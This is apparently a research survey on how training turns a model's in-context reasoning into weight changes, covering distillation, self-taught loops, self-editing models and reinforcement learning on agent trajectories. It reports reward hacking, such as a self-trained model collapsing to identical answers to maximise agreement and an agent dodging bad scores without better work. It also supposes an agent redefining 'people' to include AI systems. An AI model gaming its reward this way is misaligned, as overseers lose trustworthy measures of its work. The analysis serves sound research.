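The effect the developer intended may even be a minor part of what passes from teacher to student. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In the usual OPSD set-up, the teacher has a worked solution and is also in thinking mode, while the student has neither. Adhinarta and colleagues varied the two separately. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on three maths competitions with thinking mode off. The untrained model scored 19.3% in this mode.

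| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Teacher in thinking mode | Teacher not in thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| The correct solution | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| No solution | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| The solution to a different problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |

Almost all the improvement came from thinking mode, and the correct solution added nothing. The students picked up the teacher's way of working. Their answers grew several times longer, and in some setups more than half contained the marker that ends thinking, even though thinking mode was off.

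*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) found the same pattern and looked for the point at which the solution's influence is lost. The solution did help the teacher solve problems. On those that the 8B model had failed in 12 attempts, the teacher's accuracy was 59% with the solution and zero without it. But when teachers had to say whether a partly finished attempt was correct so far, they caught at most about a quarter of the errors, even with the solution. Knowing the answer did not make them reliable judges of a student's attempt, and judging attempts is closer to what OPSD needs from a teacher than solving problems is.

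Thinking mode can't be the whole explanation. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) switched it off for both teacher and student in the 4B and 8B models and still found large gains. On one competition, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 28% to 45% when the teacher had the correct solution, and to 56% when it had the solution to a different problem. Worked examples from physics lowered accuracy and caused many answers to repeat endlessly. The teacher's context clearly mattered in these experiments, but more because of the kind of writing it encouraged than because of the answer it contained.

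The two sets of results conflict when thinking mode is off and the teacher is given no solution. Adhinarta and colleagues found little change in accuracy, whereas Ichihara and colleagues found that the 4B model's accuracy fell from 23% to 1%. If the teacher and student have the same weights and the same prompt, the loss starts at zero and the student has nothing to learn. A drop that large must therefore come from a remaining difference between the prompts or from the training procedure.

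These findings don't show that OPCD's lessons were equally irrelevant. A worked solution applies to one problem, while a lesson such as "avoid the squares marked H" applies to every game, so training has something stable to write into the weights. In the OPCD table's experiments, the teacher and student were also the same size and in the same mode, so any difference between them came from the context. But Ye and colleagues didn't test a list of irrelevant lessons, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from what the lessons said. Their teacher's prompt also asked the model to explain which lessons it was using. Because that request is part of the context too, it pushes the student towards citing lessons it can't see.

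The same would apply to the agent in Herd's example, which concluded during a long task that "people" includes some AI systems. Suppose its notes also contain a useful debugging lesson, and a developer distils the notes to teach that lesson. If the notes make the teacher hesitate before deleting another system's files, the student learns the hesitation wherever it shows up on the training inputs. If none of those inputs involves deleting files, the hesitation is not directly part of the target, and whether the student acquires it depends on how the rest of the training generalises. The developer would have to compare what the model does with and without the notes on the inputs they plan to use, because reading the notes wouldn't tell them which of these will happen.

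## How do self-taught reasoning loops train a model on its own solutions?

Context distillation trains a model to answer as it would with a given context, whether or not those answers are right. A self-taught reasoning loop adds a test. The model attempts many problems, software keeps the attempts that pass, and the model trains on their text. A line of reasoning that the model found once, while its weights were fixed, can then become part of the weights.

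### The STaR algorithm

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, gave an early version of this loop. It needs a large set of problems with known answers, but only about ten of them need worked reasoning. It goes as follows:

1. The model reads the worked examples, then writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem.
2. A program compares each answer with the known one and keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer.
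3. The model retries each problem it got wrong, this time with the correct answer marked in the prompt. The program keeps the new reasoning if it ends in that answer, but removes the hint from the prompt.
4. The developer fine-tunes the original model on everything the program kept, which means training it further on this small dataset.
5. The new model goes back to step 1, and the loop repeats until accuracy stops rising.

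Because step 4 always starts from the original weights, each round inherits only the text that the previous round's model wrote.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt. It scored 60.0% when trained to give answers without reasoning, and 72.5% when trained with STaR instead. A model about 30 times larger, trained on answers alone, scored 73.0%.

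Without step 3, the loop stalls when it reaches problems the model never solves, since these add nothing to the training data. Hints helped most with addition. After one round with hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. Without them, the model learned to add numbers of one length at a time. On CommonsenseQA, hints raised the final score from 68.8% to 72.5%, perhaps partly because they let the model train on more of the questions. On school maths problems, they made almost no difference (10.7% with hints, 10.1% without).

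Step 3 resembles context distillation, with the correct answer as the context. The model samples reasoning *r* from *p*(*r* | *x*, *y*), where *x* is the problem and *y* the answer, and is then trained to produce *r* given only *x*, which is *p*(*r* | *x*). But someone who knows the answer can justify it without being able to find it. In one worked example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the explanation is that "grocery cart makes the most sense" among the choices. A model trained on many sentences like this may learn to sound sure of a conclusion before it has a reason for it.

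### How a rare solution becomes common

STaR makes one attempt at each problem before the hint, but later loops usually make many. Suppose a model solves a problem in only 2% of its attempts, because the solution depends on a way of seeing the problem that it rarely hits on. The chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^64 ≈ 0.73.

If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, 64 attempts will contain 1.3 successes on average. The filter discards everything else, so an approach that appeared in 2% of the attempts makes up all of the training text for that problem. If training raises the success rate to 10%, the next 64 attempts will contain about six successes on average, and the chance of none falls to about 0.1%.

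The loop can train the model on a solution only if the model finds it. If the model solves a problem 0.02% of the time, 64 attempts have a 1.3% chance of producing a correct solution. Even when a rare solution appears, it is a small part of the dataset, because a problem the model solves 90% of the time supplies about 58 correct attempts out of 64, unless the developer limits how many to keep.

The filter also checks the answer rather than the reasoning. If a problem has five options, and the model reasons soundly in 2% of its 64 attempts and guesses in the rest, it will produce about 12.5 lucky guesses and 1.3 sound solutions. Only 9% of the text that passes the filter would then contain sound reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found that more varied sampling produced more right answers from wrong reasoning, and that models trained on these answers did worse. In the addition task, the written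 working eventually became meaningless. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that, in reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers did not ensure that a model's answer depended on its written reasoning or that another model could work out the answer from that reasoning.

Whenever an agent's work passes the test, its reasoning goes into the training data, including any unrelated ideas, such as "AI systems are people".

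### Why judging must be easier than generating

A model can learn from its own filtered answers only if the filter selects answers that are better than the model's average. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the generation-verification gap as the average quality of the answers after filtering minus their average quality before.

For example, suppose a model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time, and its judge accepts 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The accepted answers are 0.32/(0.32 + 0.18) = 64% correct, so the gap is 24 points. If the judge accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the accepted ones would still be 40% correct, and training on them would teach the model nothing about which answers are right.

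Song and colleagues had models judge 128 of their own answers to each maths problem. The smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every judging method, even though they solved some problems. With some methods, the gap grew with the computing power used in training, once the researchers adjusted for how much room each model had to improve. Most models showed no gap on questions of fact, probably because checking a fact from memory is about as hard as recalling it.

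### Known answers, checkers and the model's own opinion

Known answers, as in STaR, come from outside the model and are usually reliable, but someone has to supply them.

A checker is an automatic test that decides whether an output counts as correct. With one, the model can also set the problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one model to invent programming tasks and solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. The model must work out the output from the program and input, the input from the program and output, or the program from a short description and several inputs and outputs. Python runs the program to find the true output, so nobody has to write an answer key. The software rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results when run twice.

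The model earns 1 for a correct solution. For setting a task, it earns 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of its own attempts at the task that succeed. It earns nothing for a task if all its attempts succeed or all fail. A task it solves once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, and one it solves seven times in eight earns 0.125. This favours tasks the model can only just solve.

The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. Training still raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score from 56.6% to 61.6% on standard coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on maths tests. Its combined average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems people had collected. The 14-billion-parameter version gained more. A version built on Llama-3.1-8B sometimes wrote worrying reasoning.

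Python provides feedback from outside the model, which is one of the four conditions in the gradualist argument. But the feedback covers only what a program outputs, and the model chooses which programs to write. In Turner's story, by contrast, the trainers choose the situations that test the agent's values. Absolute Zero's reward doesn't lead the model to set itself tasks that would test its values, and Python couldn't grade such tasks.

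The third option is to base the reward on the model's own answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a maths model answer each problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. With two training sets, the model's best accuracy on new problems was roughly the same as that of a model trained on the known answers. With a third, harder set, accuracy rose at first but began to fall after 400 to 600 training steps, while the model trained on known answers kept improving.

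By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earned the highest possible reward because the answers all agreed. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training before the collapse. A developer can detect it with a small set of problems with known answers, which brings back some outside feedback.

Majority voting also works against rare discoveries. If 2% of the attempts reach the right answer and 30% agree on a wrong one, the wrong answer is rewarded and the right one gets no reward. The right answer would win only if the wrong answers were so varied that each appeared in fewer than 2% of the attempts.

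### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If training can only reinforce solutions the model has already produced, it might make the model more reliable without giving it new abilities. Researchers have debated this mainly for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to decide the reward.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR using pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in maths, coding and image-based problems. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter model's pass@128 was about 9 percentage points higher before RLVR than after.

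A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 1%. Its average chance of solving a problem is 15.5% with one attempt and about 96% with 256. If training raises A to 80% and lowers B to zero, the average rises to 40% with one attempt but falls to 50% with 256. Training could easily miss the correct solutions to B. In the researchers' training runs, the model made only eight attempts at each problem at a time, and at a 1% success rate, eight attempts have only about an 8% chance of including a success.

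Yue and colleagues also checked some of the reasoning by hand. Most of the hardest problems that the original models solved had at least one correct solution with valid reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. In another test, an original model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, as expected if it could already produce them, but this test used only two problems. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend what it could solve.

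By contrast, Liu and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that reinforcement learning can, if run for long enough, find strategies that the original model doesn't reach even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues had left open whether longer training would change their result.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) creates new abilities by improving simple skills that the model then combines. Suppose a problem takes ten independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about 6 times in a million, too rarely for sampling to find a correct solution. If training on easier problems raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the hard problem about 35% of the time, without having trained on a solution to it.

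*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that standard RLVR gets no signal from problems with no correct attempt, and argues that RLVR needs outside structure, such as a series of problems that gradually get harder. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Repeated sampling on a fixed set of hard problems mostly reinforces what the model can already do, while well-chosen easier problems can lead it to solutions it would almost never have found before. Absolute Zero's reward for setting problems might provide such a series automatically.

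### Models that write their own training data

In the loops described so far, the developer decides how the model's text becomes a weight update. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave the model some control over this in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. In their method, SEAL, the model writes a "self-edit" consisting of training data and sometimes settings such as the learning rate.

SEAL has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and lists its implications, which together form a "self-edit". Software fine-tunes a copy of the model on this self-edit, and the copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the model trains on the self-edits that produced the best copies, so it learns to write better training text.

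The researchers tested SEAL on encyclopedia passages with a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage, after training on one passage at a time or on 200 together.

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's list | 39.7 | 41.0 |
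| Passage and GPT-4.1's list | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped the model answer questions. Training on restatements of its content helped a great deal, and after two rounds of the outer loop, the model's own lists worked slightly better than those written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

In a second experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model chose how to transform the examples in a visual puzzle and how to train on them. The share of self-edits that led to a correct solution rose from 20% to 72.5%. The researchers tested the model on only eight puzzles, chosen because it could solve them with the right settings.

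SEAL rewards a self-edit only for its effect on questions about the passage it is based on. When the researchers applied self-edits one after another, the model gradually got worse at answering questions about earlier passages. Harm to other behaviour would also not lower the reward unless someone added a test for it. Every passage needs questions with known answers, and evaluating a single self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds.

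SEAL uses fixed instructions for producing the model's training data, but *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) let the model write those instructions too. When it could also look back at earlier instructions, it performed nearly as well as with the best human-written ones.

### A model that edits its own weights

SEAL still uses gradient descent to change the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model change its weights directly. The model sees its graded answers to practice maths problems and writes Python code that reads and replaces its weights. The software blocks gradients and optimisers. In each session, the model can run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or examine its internal representations.

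The model found that it failed many problems because it never stopped writing, although nearly all of the answers it finished were correct. In one session, it compared its representations in 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and calculated the direction *u* in which they differed on average. It then replaced each of two weight matrices *W* in an early layer with *W* − 0.05*uu*ᵀ*W*, which reduces their output along *u* by 5%. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

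The researchers then ran eight sessions in which software tested each proposed edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model submitted nothing in five sessions. The edits it submitted in the other three raised accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, though the 0.5-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The best edit raised one bias term by 0.5 in all 48 of the model's linear-attention layers. The edited model solved one problem on which the original had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering.

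Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose and never fell over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one, and three unrelated edits would have a one-in-six chance of appearing in order of increasing accuracy.

The model also repaired a copy of itself in which the researchers had replaced part of one matrix with noise. The undamaged model did the reasoning and found the faulty matrix. It then limited the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, which raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Limiting only the faulty matrix would have raised it to 55.0%.

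Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, the 4-billion one withdrew its edits, and the 9-billion one reduced its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The researchers conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but each smaller model completed only one session on its own weights. The 27-billion model also withdrew its edit when it had the same limit on answer length.

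In these sessions, the model turned a conclusion it reached in context into a weight change without any training data. The whole change was applied at once, after a test that it could only pass or fail. Raising a bias in 48 layers can affect what the model writes on any subject, but the edits were tested only on maths problems. Fan and colleagues recommend that people also evaluate every self-edited model for safety and approve it before it is used.

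## What does reinforcement learning on agent trajectories write into the weights?

A self-taught loop such as STaR trains only on the attempts that pass its test. Reinforcement learning also trains on the failures, making the text in them less probable. Developers now apply it to agent trajectories, each a full record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations on one task. A trajectory often gets one score, so the outcome of the task can make any idea the agent had along the way more or less probable.

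### AlphaZero as the simple case

DeepMind's AlphaZero, a 2017 program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, is a clear example of training that stores a discovery in a network's weights. Its neural network gave each legal move a probability and estimated who would win. Before each move, a search explored hundreds of continuations and produced better probabilities than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network to match the search. If the network gave a sacrifice 5% and the search settled on 60%, the update raised the network's probability towards 60%, and the next search started from the improved guess.

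Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's trained network for chess concepts that human players lacked. They looked for directions in its internal representations that separated the lines its search selected from inferior ones, and kept those that another network could learn from and that were missing from human games. Four top grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying positions that illustrated these concepts. The test was small, but it suggests that training on the output of a search can store new concepts in the weights as well as improve the network's moves.

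AlphaZero's concepts could change without affecting its goal, because the rules of chess determine who wins regardless of the concepts the network uses. No such rules cover everything that the developer of a software-repair agent cares about. The agent also usually has no search that compares the alternatives at each step, so training has to work backwards from the final result.

### From eight attempts to one update

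A widely used method is GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for maths problems. Applied to an agent, it has four steps:

1. Software gives the model the same task several times, each time in a fresh copy of the environment, such as a code repository with its tests.
2. In each attempt, the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and continues until it finishes or runs out of room.
3. A checker or a judge gives each attempt a reward *R*.
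4. The software works out how far each reward lies above or below the group's average. The update then raises the probability of every token the model wrote in the better attempts and lowers it in the worse ones.

The number that sets the direction and strength of the push is called the advantage. For attempt *i*, it is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose one of eight attempts passes the test and earns 1, while the other seven earn 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The success gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331 ≈ +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125/0.331 ≈ −0.38. The eight advantages add up to zero.

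When rewards are only 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on *q*, the share of attempts that succeed (*Token Hidden Reward*, 2025). A success gets an advantage of √((1 − *q*)/*q*) and a failure gets −√(*q*/(1 − *q*)). The last two columns of the table omit the division by the standard deviation.

| Successes in 8 | Each success | Each failure | Success, undivided | Failure, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
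| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.500 | −0.500 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal | no signal | no signal |

A rare success is reinforced much more strongly than a common one, which helps a new approach that works only occasionally. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation increases the advantages when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

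The division can also magnify trivial differences. If all eight attempts solve the task but one earns 0.99 instead of 1 for being slightly too long, that attempt gets −2.65, the same as a complete failure among seven successes. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for dropping the division. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, describes agent training that also uses only the difference from the mean.

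Other parts of the method keep each update small. In GLM-5's training on reasoning problems, the update stops raising a token's probability once it is 28% higher than when the model wrote the token, and stops lowering it once it is 20% lower. Many updates in the same direction can still add up to a large change.

### A remark in a successful run

The agent in Herd's example concluded that "people" includes some AI systems. Suppose a developer has it attempt, eight times, the task of freeing disk space on a shared server so that a broken program runs again. Seven attempts fail. In the eighth, the agent writes that the other AI agents on the server are people too and that it should leave their files alone. It then finds a huge duplicate log and deletes it, and the program runs.

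Every token in the eighth attempt gets +2.65, including the remark about people. The checker tested only whether the program ran, not whether the remark was true or had helped.

If the remark were a single choice with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*s*), an update would change *s* by η*A*(1 − *p*). With η = 0.1 and a starting *p* of 0.10, one update with an advantage *A* of 2.65 would raise *p* to about 0.12, and ten such updates would raise it to about 0.45. A real remark has many tokens, and changing one probability affects others, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

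If the remark is unrelated to success, the pushes cancel out on average. Suppose it appears at random in two of the eight attempts. One time in four, those two include the one success, and their advantages add up to +2.27. Otherwise both are failures and the sum is −0.76, so the average over many such groups is zero.

But cancelling out takes many attempts, and a conclusion may appear in too few of them. The remark could also be correlated with success without causing it. If the agent is more likely both to solve the task and to think about who is affected when it reasons carefully, training will reinforce both habits. If concern for other agents' files instead makes it run out of time, training could make the remark less likely, again without any judgement about who counts as a person.

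OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less serious case in the company's own models. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

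The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt. But as training went on, creature words also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI takes this as evidence that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. This case differs from the disk-space example because the reward itself favoured the words. Counting uses of "goblin" is also much easier than noticing that a model has started using "people" in a wider sense.

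### Which text the update reaches

GLM-5's developers train only on tokens the model generated, not on the environment's replies. If the agent reads "AI systems are people" in an old notes file, the update makes the actions that followed more or less likely when the notes are present, but it doesn't directly make the agent more likely to write that sentence.

Unlike context distillation, reinforcement learning normally leaves the agent's notes in place. The agent could therefore become very good at using its notes but still depend on them, unless some training tasks omit them.

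Reinforcement learning can directly train the notes that an agent writes during a task. Cursor's Composer 2 summarises its own work when it runs out of context, then continues from the summary. The final reward applies to every token in the chain, including the summaries, which is meant to reinforce summaries that keep the information the agent will need. If a summary also carries forward a new idea of who counts as a person, the tokens expressing that idea receive the same reward as the rest.

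Some agents also retain their reasoning for longer than before. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that keep all their earlier reasoning while they use tools, even after the user sends a new message. The previous version discarded it when a new message arrived. A conclusion from early in a task can therefore influence many later actions, all of which may enter the same trajectory.

### Can finer feedback separate the useful parts?

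Giving every token the same credit works tolerably for short answers but becomes less informative as trajectories grow. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment, the problem of working out which decisions led to a result. An answer to a maths problem runs from about 500 tokens to more than 30,000. Agent trajectories routinely exceed 100,000 tokens, and in one software engineering set-up they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

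*TRACE* (2026) describes the problem for failed runs, where many useful actions get the same penalty as the mistake that caused the failure. Papers such as *Self-Credit* (2026) still took this uniform credit as their starting point in October 2026.

One alternative is to score each step. *DeepSeekMath* included a version of GRPO in which a second model does this for each solution. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. Suppose a trajectory has three steps: the remark about people, which scores 0, a useful search, which scores +1, and a mistaken edit, which scores −0.5. Training can then encourage the search, which gets an advantage of +0.5, and discourage the edit, which gets −0.5. But the remark also gets +0.5, because the scores after it have a positive total.

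In *DeepSeekMath*'s experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, scoring steps worked better than scoring only the answer. *TRACE* gives each turn its own credit and raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a difficult search test from 7.2 to 35.6. The 7.2 is the untrained model's score, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from crediting each turn separately.

Step scores also help when every attempt in a group fails, since comparing final results then gives no signal. *TRCA* (2026) uses a rubric to score individual steps for this kind of training. Step scores are noisier, however, because each depends on the situation the agent was in. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore mixes credit for the whole run with credit for the step, in proportions that depend on how improbable the model's own words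 were. Its method had the highest average success rates of those compared on simulated household and shopping tasks.

A record of an agent's actions and their results may not contain enough information to assign credit. Zhang proves this with a case that can be pictured as a server with a hidden fault, present half the time. The agent restarts the server only when the fault is present, and it always succeeds. In one possible case, restarting always works and leaving the server alone works only without the fault. In another, leaving it alone always works and restarting works only with the fault. Restarting raises the average chance of success by 50 points in the first case and lowers it by 50 in the second, yet records that omit the fault are identical in both.

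The remedy is to restore the environment to the moment before a decision, try something else and compare the results. In the disk-space task, a developer could save the server's state, remove the remark and run the agent from that point many times. If the agent succeeds as often without the remark, the remark deserved no credit. But the comparison still uses the task's reward, so it would not show whether the remark had changed how the agent treats other systems in ways the reward doesn't measure.

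Written feedback can target such a change directly. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist. The agent receives an error, carries on and makes hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake hardly affects its final reward. To correct it, Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and uses context distillation on that turn only, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole trajectory.

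A developer who disagreed with the agent about what "people" means could insert "here, 'people' means human beings" at the turn where it wrote the remark. The student would then learn to reason differently at that point, even if the task had succeeded. This requires someone to notice the remark and know what the agent should have written. It also trains only one turn, so the wider concept might survive in other tasks or in actions the agent takes without explaining itself.

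### How developers train agents

The GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 reports show that current models go through several of these methods one after another. GLM-5 first learns from examples, including agent trajectories that its developers improved by using specialised reinforcement learning and discarding poor attempts. They keep mistakes in these trajectories but exclude them from the training target, so the model can learn to recover from an error without learning to make it. The training target would still include a remark about people unless the filter marked it as a mistake.

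Reinforcement learning follows, first on reasoning and then on agent tasks. For the agent stage, the team built more than 10,000 software environments from real problem reports and their fixes, in nine programming languages. Tests check that the fault is fixed and that everything that worked before still works. The team discards attempts that fail because the environment crashed, since those failures don't reflect the model's choices.

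A later stage covers ordinary conversation and uses human-written answers as a guide to style. The team found that optimising only on model-written answers tends to make a model wordy and formulaic. A final round of distillation restores skills that the earlier stages weakened.

The weights can change in the middle of an attempt. The training systems for GLM-5 and Composer 2 generate trajectories and update the model at the same time to avoid leaving hardware idle, so later tokens in a long run may come from newer weights than earlier ones. GLM-5's developers discard trajectories that began too many versions ago. This kind of training can therefore correct a discovery soon after the model makes it, whereas a discovery made after release may go uncorrected until the company trains its next model.

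DeepSeek trains a separate specialist for each field, first on examples and then with GRPO. It merges more than ten specialists into one model by on-policy distillation with reverse KL. A behavior that one specialist learned during reinforcement learning can therefore reach the final model without another test of whether it helps.

For tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek has the model judge its own trajectories against written rubrics. The developers train its judging and its ordinary work together, and report that this gives robust scores with few human annotations. But these scores could miss a change in the model's concepts. For example, if a rubric penalises harm to people and the model comes to treat some AI systems as people, it may apply the wider meaning both when it acts and when it judges, because it uses the same weights for both. The change would then not show up in the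 score. Human annotations could reveal it, but only if they cover such cases.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also suggests that reinforcement learning may add new abilities. It shows success in one attempt and success within many attempts both rising throughout training, on held-out problems and on tasks from Cursor's own engineers, whereas Yue and colleagues found a trade-off between the two. Agents trained Cursor's way may therefore learn some solutions that the original model rarely or never found.

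### Training on users' reactions

Tests leave out much of what users care about, so Cursor also trains on how users respond. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains the model on whether users accept or reject its suggestions.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues apply a similar method to Cursor's coding agent. They collect billions of tokens from interactions with the current model, turn users' reactions into rewards, update the weights and run tests before releasing the result. A full cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also found ways to avoid bad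 scores without doing better work, and the team had to correct this.

Each released version still has fixed weights, but new versions now come hours apart instead of months. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how learning from users might weaken a model's refusals. People who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so a model that learns from their satisfaction may gradually refuse less, even if nobody is trying to manipulate it. This scenario is hypothetical, and Cursor's published figures are about coding, not refusals.

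Users could provide a correction that a unit test can't. If the agent refuses to delete an unused AI agent's files because it considers that agent a person, an annoyed user may complain, which lowers the reward. But the reward reflects what the user wanted at that moment, so it would also fall if the agent had been right to hesitate.

### What companies disclose about their own transcripts

OpenAI's account of the goblins confirms that text generated during reinforcement learning can be reused as training data. Some of the model's rewarded answers contained creature words, and the company used model-generated answers in later fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The habit therefore passed to GPT-5.5, which never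 offered the Nerdy personality.

Anthropic is less specific about its training data. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The synthetic data could include agent transcripts, but we can't tell from the term alone. Another Anthropic system card has a section on large-scale monitoring of a model's internal activity during reinforcement learning, so the company does examine such transcripts, but this doesn't show that it trains later models on them.

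According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic has stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. Cursor explains its methods in unusual detail, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists Composer 2.5's additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed. None of these accounts gives the share of training text that came from a company's own agent transcripts, or how many of those transcripts contained conclusions nobody had asked the agent to reach.

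## Does a trained-in discovery work the same way as it did in context?

A model with a conclusion in its context can usually combine it with other facts, answer differently framed questions about it, and apply it to a new task. After consolidation, the model may be able to repeat the conclusion but be less able to use it in these ways.

### The same facts in context and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then asked it the same questions. In the prompt, they included the whole training set, or a sample of it for the largest datasets. The fine-tuned model answered without the training set in its prompt. They scored the model by which of several possible answers it assigned the highest probability.

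One dataset described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description in training, and the model was tested on naming the celebrity from the description. It was right almost every time with the dataset in context, but almost never after plain fine-tuning.

Next-token training explains much of this, because it raises the probability of the description after the name but does not directly raise the probability of the name after the description. A model with the sentence in its context can look up either half. The near-zero score still exaggerates the problem, since guessing among four names would have given about 25%. The fine-tuned model always favored names that had ended training sentences, and this bias may have hidden some of what it had learned.

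The gap was smaller when the facts supported one another. Lampinen and colleagues wrote 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words with nonsense ones. The articles might state that "gruds" are "abmes" and that "abmes" are "rony" (standing for "dogs", "mammals" and "warm-blooded"), and the researchers would ask the model what gruds are like. The model still did better with the articles in context, but the fine-tuned model now scored above chance on reversed facts. The researchers suggest that related facts gave it another way to reach the answer.

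One of their tests closely resembles Herd's example. The training data contained a single fact about a category, the larger category it belonged to, and the model had to work out everything that followed. The fine-tuned model did poorly, and having the articles in context barely helped. "Some AI systems are people" also places something in a larger category, and the agent has to work out what follows. Familiar words should make this easier, since the model did much worse in context when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. But the agent also learned a great deal about people and AI systems under the old classification, and that knowledge may interfere.

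Context doesn't always work better than fine-tuning. In a smaller Gemini model, plain fine-tuning did better on some of the tests, including syllogisms. The study also covered only one family of models.

### Training on the consequences

Lampinen and colleagues closed much of the gap by using the model's in-context abilities to improve its training data. They asked a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, and to list what followed from each document when combined with the others. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences scored nearly as well as in-context learning on the celebrity test, and better on several others. The inferences added no new information, but they spelled out what the model would otherwise have had to work out. SEAL relies on the same effect when it trains a model on a passage's implications.

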